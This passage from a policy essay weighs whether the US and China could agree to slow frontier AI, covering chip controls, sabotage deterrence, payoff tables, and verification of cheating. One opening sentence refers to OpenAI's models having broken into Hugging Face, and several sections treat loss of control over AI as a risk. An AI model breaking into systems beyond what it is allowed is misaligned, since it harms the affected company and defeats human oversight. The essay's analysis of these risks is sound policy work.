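The think tank also wanted American officials to open with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then take Chinese questions. This may be the most useful item if Beijing's doubts about loss of control are the obstacle.

China Central Television's second condition was that Washington first prove its rules bind American companies. The think tank thought America had mostly met this condition. Washington had restricted some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. But the federal framework for releasing models was secret, so a Chinese official could not check how strict it was.

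The September summit produced little on AI beyond the alert channel and a plan for further talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article reported no shared definition of a threat and no commitment to discuss pacing.

Several of the best-known advocates of talking to China do not expect or want a mutual slowdown. Knight and Singer wrote that reducing risk does not mean slowing innovation. They want the two countries to discuss how to test models without sharing the results or exact methods. Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its AI safer for its own reasons, regardless of what the other does. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts his framework and rules out making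 one side's restraint conditional on the other's.

Knight and Singer's best precedent fits this model too. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China's government at first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. It later banned unauthorised editing of genes that children inherit and required central approval for research on human gene editing. China did this without a treaty and asked for nothing in return. But slowing frontier AI could put China at a serious disadvantage to the United States, which stopping these experiments did not, so a slowdown, unlike better testing, probably does need a deal.

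### What "equal terms" would mean

Suppose that American companies are six months ahead. Two governments could then sign up to "equal terms" and mean quite different things.

Equal terms might mean equal speed. If both countries halve their present pace, China needs a year instead of six months to reach the point where America is today. America's lead in time doubles, although neither side has broken a promise or gained an unfair advantage. To an American this can look like an even-handed slowdown. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw the American debate about slowing as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. Amodei made this easier to believe when, as Stan reported, he also asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

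Equal terms might instead mean an equal ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed limits on the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model. A country below the limit could keep advancing until it got there, so China would catch up while America waited. Wagman's brakes would work similarly, since the country in front would trigger them first. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. An equal ceiling also would not make the two countries equally powerful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into chips, notes that a country with more computing power could still run its permitted models more widely and gain economic and military advantages.

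A third possibility is to let the follower catch up. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that other developers could catch up to near the frontier. China has the most to gain from this version. An American president would have to give up the lead on purpose, and Trump has said he wants to keep it.

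Goldstein and Salib are right that near-equals have the most reason to want a truce, but equality also makes a truce harder to keep, because each side has less time to respond if the other breaks it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what happens when a leader stops and a follower six months behind does not. In his main example, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It loses that source when the leader stops, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The catch-up time also shrinks while both sides keep their word, because both go on adding chips. Two years into a pause, it has fallen from twelve months to less than six. Gan's inputs are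 assumptions, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. If he and Gan are both roughly right, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat even if China promised nothing, though not enough to stop it from catching up.

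The two governments could also accept unequal limits and compensate the side that bears more of the burden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war to stop it from developing superintelligence. Under the resulting agreement, most of the monitoring applies to the United States, because China has little computing power to inspect. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

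If the deal preserved America's lead, China would need compensation, most obviously in chips. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) opposes any exchange of looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan would walk away from the talks if looser controls were all Chinese officials wanted. Yet Beall's hosts brought up export controls first.

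## The case that restraint must be won by pressure

The export controls that Beall's hosts complained about are American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls evidently hurt, and some Americans think that gives the United States something to bargain with. They doubt that China will slow down out of goodwill or because someone explains the danger well, but they think it might if continuing to race left it worse off than a deal would.

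Those who think restraint must be won by pressure disagree about how to apply it, and their plans partly undercut one another. Anthropic wants the United States to build a long lead and negotiate from it. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want Washington to threaten China's progress and then trade the threat away. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the fear of sabotage to hold both countries back.

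### Lead first, then negotiate

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. In the other, Washington lets these practices continue. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Chinese companies make up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

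Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic thinks that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful about safety. It also expects a long lead to draw other countries towards American AI and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Anthropic concludes that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage".

The extra time would help American companies whatever China does. American leverage explains why China might talk, but it does much less to explain why China would slow down, since a country two years behind has good reason to hurry. The paper's hopes for China are dialogue and some influence over its safety practices, and Amodei added pacing to the company's aims only in September. His November essay still put "holding the line on export controls" alongside coordination with China.

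Bessent made the argument more bluntly in May, when he said that China was talking because America was ahead. In the same interview, Lawder reported, he said that the United States would build its own values and practices into its safeguards and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could fairly object that this plan left little to negotiate.

The history of the talks only partly supports Bessent. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, noted that official talks on AI safety had stopped for two years before the governments agreed to resume them. America was ahead throughout that time, so a lead was not enough to keep China talking. A sudden, visible jump may matter more. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in response to its Mythos model, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a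 Gatling gun. Fear of that kind might help explain the timing of Beijing's return better than the lead does.

Anthropic also stands to make money from the policies it recommends. Its Chinese competitors sell cheaper models, and it accuses some of them of copying American ones through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Karpf points out that the company has been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. This financial interest is a reason to check its figures against other people's. The same caution applies to Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, because it loses sales when Washington tightens controls.

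### How much leverage the United States has

In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. In June, Drexel also estimated the lead in months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes America can build would therefore be several times the current lead.

The gap in compute is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, which projected that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing faster. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make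 America Lose The Race With China* starts from a similar tenfold advantage and estimates that the safety rules most advocates ask for, which stop well short of a pause, would change the race by only 1 or 2 percent.

The research firm Rhodium Group published newer projections in *Recursive Self-Denial* on 2 December 2026. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, Washington restricts that access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences that had let some Chinese companies buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.

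| US policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without strict enforcement the 2027 figure would be about 6 or 7, so enforcement would roughly double America's advantage within a year or so. That increase is a good measure of Washington's leverage. Huawei is estimated to make only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, which would suggest an American advantage far larger than sixfold. A good part of the difference is probably American-designed chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented, and Washington can try to cut off further supplies.

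By 2030, America's compute lead depends much more on how quickly Chinese chip factories expand. If they expand quickly, America would have five times China's compute even with strict enforcement, the same lead it would have under a lax policy if they expanded slowly. Anyone who wants to use chips as leverage therefore has reason to do so soon.

It is harder to estimate how many months of lead a compute advantage provides. Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to American ones with perhaps a sixth of America's compute, which could mean that chips matter less than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic responds that much of this progress depends on American technology. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. It also cites federal charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro,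 who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic adds that finding more efficient methods itself takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run experiments.

According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks believe that America can safely slow its AI development only if something also slows China. But if Chinese progress depends on American advances, an American slowdown would itself slow China somewhat, as Gan's model implied. Partly for this reason, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it abroad later.

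### Threaten, then trade

In March 2025 Goldstein and Salib argued for cooperation and said little about force. By October 2026 they were less hopeful about what an invitation could achieve. They expected China to refuse permanent second place, so they wanted Washington to back its offer with a threat. Under the deal they proposed in an article subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing", America would give up the throttling and both countries would slow down.

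The argument depends on what China expects without a deal. If Chinese leaders think they can keep buying, renting and copying their way towards the frontier, a treaty that freezes them in second place is worse for them than carrying on. But if they expect a rival to have twelve times their compute instead of six, a slower race begins to look attractive, provided that the treaty also leaves them a way to catch up.

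Goldstein and Salib therefore disagree with Anthropic about what the lead is for. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead keeps growing, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". If Goldstein and Salib are right, China will reject a deal that preserves that lead, however much pressure comes with it. An American president would have to threaten to widen the gap to get a deal that might let it close, and then defend that deal at home.

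Such a threat works only if Washington has measures left to impose, and in 2026 it went ahead with many of them without asking for pacing in return. On 22 October Bessent proposed unusually broad bans on American investment in Chinese technology, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. In November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department stopped Chinese AI developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres. The same rule required licences for five countries from which chips were likely to leak to China, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Washington could still offer to lift these measures, but people tend to value the lifting of a restriction less once they have started to work around it.

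Washington had earlier given up some of its leverage in exchange for money rather than limits on AI. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, recounts how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after Trump had first asked for 20 percent. In December the administration approved sales of the more capable H200, and by the May summit it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, as Reuters reported. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that America was getting little in return.

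China can apply pressure too. It answered earlier American controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals that American manufacturers depend on. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two countries escalated their restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to ease them. Afterwards, the Trump administration held off on new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. Its reluctance to risk retaliation over spying may make American threats to throttle China's AI industry less credible.

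The measures of October and November make the threat more believable than it was in January. But Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely not commit either way, because of worry about Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of Trump's technology advisers. That would be a poor basis for this kind of bargain, which requires Chinese leaders to believe that the pressure would come if they refused and stop if they agreed. They have little reason to believe it would stop, since the Biden administration imposed the original chip controls without offering to slow American AI in return.

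### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) described a harsher kind of pressure. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence. States would therefore use force to stop a rival's attempt, starting with cyberattacks on its data centres and going as far as physical strikes on the computing and power facilities that frontier training needs. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

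Each government holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt, so restraint requires no treaty or trust. Since America is ahead, Chinese sabotage of American projects matters most. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the argument into separate claims. The first, on which the rest depend, is that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if America alone gets superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expect only to become somewhat poorer and weaker, they have no reason to risk a war to prevent it.

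Governments that do expect the worst would still need to know when to act. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum with no single threshold. Governments watching from outside would find it hard to tell an ordinary new model from the start of a runaway advance. If they attacked too early, they could start a war over a routine product, while waiting too long would make the attack useless. Damage to a data centre might also set the victim back only a few months if copies of its models survived elsewhere.

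Under this kind of deterrence, both countries could keep improving their commercial models and weapons as long as neither seemed about to pull far ahead. This is much less restrictive than pacing, but it might make pacing more attractive, since a government that has agreed to visible limits is less likely to have its data centres attacked by mistake.

The argument made by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fits badly with Anthropic's plan, which expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. If they are right, China would have most reason to attack when the American lead was one or two years and growing. Both views could hold at different times, since a lead might deter ordinary military aggression for years and then provoke an attack when it seemed about to become permanent.

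### Whether pressure backfires

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American pressure had already badly damaged the prospects for restraint. No set of safety rules can work worldwide without China, and the essay blames chip controls for keeping the two governments from agreeing on any. It recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though by 2025 he was among the strongest advocates of winning that race.

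Chinese suspicion has grown since then. Thorbecke reported in September that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain the country. The experts quoted by Qi saw the American debate about slowing down in much the same way. Thorbecke proposes keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips", while Goldstein and Salib propose nearly the opposite.

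Events in November partly support the advocates of pressure. The new chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen summit or the agreement on human involvement in military decisions that AsiaOne reported. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi said the two countries must "manage differences", though they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Beijing can evidently talk about safety under pressure. But it gave up little at Shenzhen, and its suspicion of American motives would matter far more if Washington asked it to slow Chinese companies.

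A second worry is that pressure drives China to make its own chips, which would eventually leave Washington with nothing to withhold. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling to China keeps it dependent. The Cairo Review expected pressure on Chinese companies to ease as domestic supplies grew, and reported that Schmidt himself had more or less conceded that controls had accelerated Chinese progress. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls began and that its factories still cannot match foreign ones. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

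So far the evidence supports Anthropic's position for the next year or two. After years of state support, Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. For the longer run, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) is probably right that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay might be enough for someone who wants to negotiate in 2027, but it is little use to someone who expects to stay ahead indefinitely.

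Chips are also difficult to use as a bargaining tool because Chinese companies, whose executives would gain most from a deal, seem to want them more than the government that would sign it. The National Interest wrote that China did not want the chips on offer in December 2025, and Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to build up its own industry.

The most serious objection concerns Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough using those chips, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* likewise warns that a cornered China would look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Tighter controls could increase this risk, because China would lose less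 from a halt in Taiwanese production if its companies could no longer buy or rent the chips made there.

Supporters of pressure can answer that China has many other reasons not to start a war over Taiwan, and that a China with stronger AI might be more willing to risk one. Nobody has good evidence on how Chinese leaders would weigh these things. The danger seems greatest when China has no way to end the pressure, since a government that could end it by signing an agreement would have less reason to look for leverage elsewhere. The Cairo Review proposes a small step of this kind, in which Washington would relax controls on the chips used to run existing models while the two governments held talks on advanced AI.

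Washington has applied pressure without proposing a deal. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), the American president rejected worldwide rules at the November summit. No American official has yet publicly offered to lift the controls in exchange for a Chinese slowdown, and Chinese leaders may doubt that slowing down would bring them any relief.

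## When holding back is rational

Bessent, Aschenbrenner, and Goldstein and Salib all base their predictions on what China stands to gain or lose, and they disagree largely because they assume different gains and losses. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes those assumptions easier to compare.

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. Each country gives every outcome a score, and higher is better. The scores below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

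### The prisoner's dilemma

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | America 3, China 3 | America 0, China 4 |
| America races | America 4, China 0 | America 1, China 1 |

Suppose that if China holds back, America scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, when each could have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

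In a prisoner's dilemma, America would race even if it were certain that China would pause, so reassurance from Beijing would achieve nothing by itself. That makes the problem worse than Bessent's remark about pausing implies.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for how hostile the two countries are. Safety work slows capability, so each country does less of it than would be best for both. The model leaves out disasters that hit both countries, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control is a future one. Governments often do treat distant dangers this way, but the model's conclusion depends on that omission.

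### The stag hunt

If an uncontrolled AI would also harm the country that built it, racing alone is worth less, say 2 instead of 4, while the other scores stay the same. America then does better by holding back if China holds back (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if China races (1 against 0).

This is a stag hunt, a game that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) takes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Everyone prefers stag to rabbit, but a hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits should chase one too.

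Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. On average, holding back is worth 3*p* to America, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is more than one half. The scores for when China races leave out the harm that a Chinese disaster would do to America, but including it would not change the threshold. The harm would be about the same whether or not America was also racing, so it would lower both scores by the same amount.

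Trust is valuable in a stag hunt, so it matters which game the two countries are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how likely the builder is to lose control, and on how bad that would be compared with how good winning would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough to make the race a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. One reader objected that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold.

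Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add the question of how much haste helps. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Two equally matched countries each have a one-in-two chance of arriving first. If one rushes and the other is careful, the careful one's chance drops to *x*, so rushing gains the hasty one 0.5 − *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

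(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* is the value of arriving first, *B* the value of arriving second and *c* the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear. Say first place is worth 10 points more than second, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance against a hasty one. Rushing then gains 3 points, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the danger costs more than that. If the careful country's chance is 40 percent, rushing gains only 1 point.

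Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger of racing to build powerful AI grows with the size of the prize, which people who want to race usually assume is huge. If an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces escaped control, it would also threaten the government of the country that built it. In the paper's illustrative scores, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those scores, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

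They also describe a case in which a government that fears extinction races anyway. It puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either disaster or Chinese domination, outcomes it considers equally bad. The government therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. But if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, the same government would abstain.

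### Catching a cheat

Restraint can make sense even in a prisoner's dilemma if a cheat is likely enough to get caught. Suppose both countries have agreed to hold back and one secretly races. With probability *d*, the other notices in time and starts racing too. The cheat then scores 1 instead of 4, so its average score is 4(1 − *d*) + 1*d*, which is 4 − 3*d*. If both keep the agreement, each scores 3. Cheating has a lower average score than that once *d* is more than one third, so inspectors who caught two breaches in five would be good enough.

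Catching a breach "in time" means catching it before the cheat has won, which is demanding. Inspectors must also catch a larger share of breaches when the prize is larger. If a successful secret race brought lasting dominance, worth 13 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than five breaches in six.

The threat of retaliation also works only if there is time to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues modelled a race with many rounds, which would end if AGI arrived in any of them. Cooperation was easier to sustain when each round was unlikely to be the last. If AI research is speeding up, the threat of retaliation may therefore be weakening, which is a reason to negotiate early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of models in which repeated play instead made competition between the United States and China fiercer, as did new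 weapons and the option of striking first. Cooperation became possible when Root added dangers to both countries that accumulate over time.

Jervis suggested dividing one big exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can see what the other has done before risking more. Two governments might slow down for three months, check on each other, and then decide whether to continue. But if AI is improving fast enough, falling three months behind may not be a small loss.

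### What the experts dispute

The positions described so far can all be restated as claims about these numbers.

| Position | What it disputes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a short lead could become permanent | Holding back alone is far worse than 0, and racing alone far better than 4 | Restraint requires near-certainty |
| Drexel in 2025: Beijing is intransigent | The chance that China holds back is well below one half | America should race even in a stag hunt |
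| Center for American Progress: the party fears losing control | Racing alone is worth less to China than holding back together | China would match American restraint |
| Goldstein and Salib: threaten to throttle China | Washington can lower China's score when both race | China needs less persuading to accept a deal |
| Wagman: make cheating detectable and costly | The chance of catching a breach can be high enough | Restraint doesn't depend on goodwill |

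The worse a country scores for holding back alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back too. The LessWrong post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that the nuclear comparison fails because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. With AGI, he argued, building it is the same as using it, so a country that loses a secret race cannot retaliate. The post replies that how bad it is to lose has no effect on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but Ash's worry still applies in the stag hunt above. If holding back alone scores −8 there, America needs to be more than 90 percent confident that China will hold back, instead of 50 percent.

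It would weaken if losing were less harmful. Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives competition between states more than anything else, and that a country able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) accordingly recommends that the United States prepare to withstand an adversary's advanced AI, whoever builds it first. Better defences could bring the −8 back towards 0 without Chinese cooperation. Anthropic's plan for a long lead would also protect the United States, but Jervis warned that a country that makes itself safe by being stronger than everyone else can also exploit others, which gives them reason to arm.

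He also warned that unless a country can make mutual racing the worst outcome for its rival, coercion will probably fail at first and later convince the rival that the country is aggressive.

### The security dilemma

Jervis's article is best known for its account of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid German trade and cut Germany off from its colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet, Britain saw it as a threat. Two countries can frighten each other this way even if both would be content with things as they are.

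American chip controls may have a similar effect if Washington sees China's drive to make its own chips as a sign of ambition rather than partly a response to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side may misjudge how strong the other is.

People who are sure of their own good intentions easily miss that others may distrust them. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Americans who see their slowdown proposals as purely about safety could make the same mistake by taking Chinese suspicion as proof that China wants to race.

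Policymakers can also leave mutual restraint out of their analysis. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither would build. Bessent's remark about pausing also leaves out mutual restraint.

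Yet Jervis did not think reassurance was always wise. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War, and the results were disastrous. China might build chips and train models as fast as it can whether it wants only to be safe or wants to dominate, so America can't tell its aim from that behaviour alone.

### When knowing more is dangerous

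Countries can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a level of skill and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, and at the maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

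Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely in the model when the teams know more about their own and each other's skill. For two teams with maximum enmity and skill anywhere from 0 to 2, the model's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows either's skill, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. Halving the enmity reduces the last two figures to 19 and 23 percent. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see how much caution it must give up to stay ahead, whereas a team without that knowledge might give up caution and gain nothing.

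This is a problem for anyone who hopes that openness will calm the race, but later work makes it a smaller one. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the higher-scoring team always wins and let luck play a part. They found that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead makes victory very likely. Otherwise it helps, partly because rivals may discover that they are far apart and stop competing so hard. Openness is therefore most dangerous in the kind of race Aschenbrenner describes. Even there, inspectors might be able to confirm that a country is being careful without revealing how capable its AI is, and in the model the danger comes from knowledge of capability.

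### Leaders and followers

The tables above treat the two countries as equals, but America is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a gap. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and they find four possible situations:

- **Harmony:** both countries pause, whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
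- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and losing to the rival is worth 0, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable between two equal rivals if catastrophe is worth less than about −1.6 and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. If one country has a big enough lead to give it an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest, it will join a pause even if it thinks catastrophe is no worse than defeat. The follower will join only if catastrophe is worth less than about −3.6.

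In this model China is harder to persuade than America, and a longer American lead makes it harder still, which is a problem for the plan to build a lead first and negotiate afterwards. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more optimistic about followers. In their model a follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. China is not weak in AI, so much depends in their model on how hostile the two countries are to each other.

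### Whether it is a race at all

All of these models assume there is something to win. The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that although Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, nobody won the electricity race in a way that mattered to nations, and every developed country has electricity today. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or didn't. The post argues that AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became overwhelming. But then its makers would have almost no chance to correct its mistakes, so anyone who insists on winning the race for this reason must also take the danger of losing control seriously.

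The post expressed doubt that AI would take off like this, but AI's growing role in AI research makes that doubt harder to defend. In a middle case, a model a few months ahead at finding software flaws could do serious damage before anyone caught up, without giving its owner permanent dominance. Holding back alone would then be harmful but survivable.

The US and China may be pursuing different goals in AI. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", whereas in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that the US concentrates on building frontier models and China on using them throughout its economy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise compares the competition to an event with several disciplines. Some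 Chinese companies are aiming for the frontier, though. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

If China mainly wants to spread AI, it might agree more readily to slow frontier development, but the agreement would be less useful to Americans who fear what China could do with the models it already has. China's aims could also change if its leaders concluded that America was about to reach superintelligence alone.

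### Who is choosing

A two-player table represents each government as one person with one set of scores. Real governments contain people with different interests, and Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also has elections to win, which may favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Jervis added that leaders cannot bind their successors. A Chinese official weighing an American promise has to consider the next president as well as the current one.

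Companies also race one another at home. OpenAI and Anthropic could replace America and China in the first table, and each could say that it would slow down if the other did. A national government can change the companies' scores by law if it is willing to, but no authority can do the same for two great powers. Extra competitors also make disaster more likely in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

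The scores are also beliefs, which leaders can revise. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising and that a joint pause may therefore be closer than people assume. They rely mostly on American opinion polls, open letters and Western governments' safety institutes, which provide little evidence about Beijing's views. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

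The game becomes a stag hunt only if beliefs change in both capitals. A president who dismisses the warnings about AI, as Trump has, still values racing alone at 4. Even if Chinese leaders fear losing control and would gladly hold back if America did, they do better by racing when they expect America to race, because their payoff is 1 instead of 0.

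## What China says about slowing down, and how it governs civilian AI

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown, China's foreign ministry answered a question about his essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all countries to promote open and inclusive AI development.

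Guo attacked the motives behind the proposal but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did the same. Two weeks later, after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, as CGTN reported in *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026).

### Slowing down as containment

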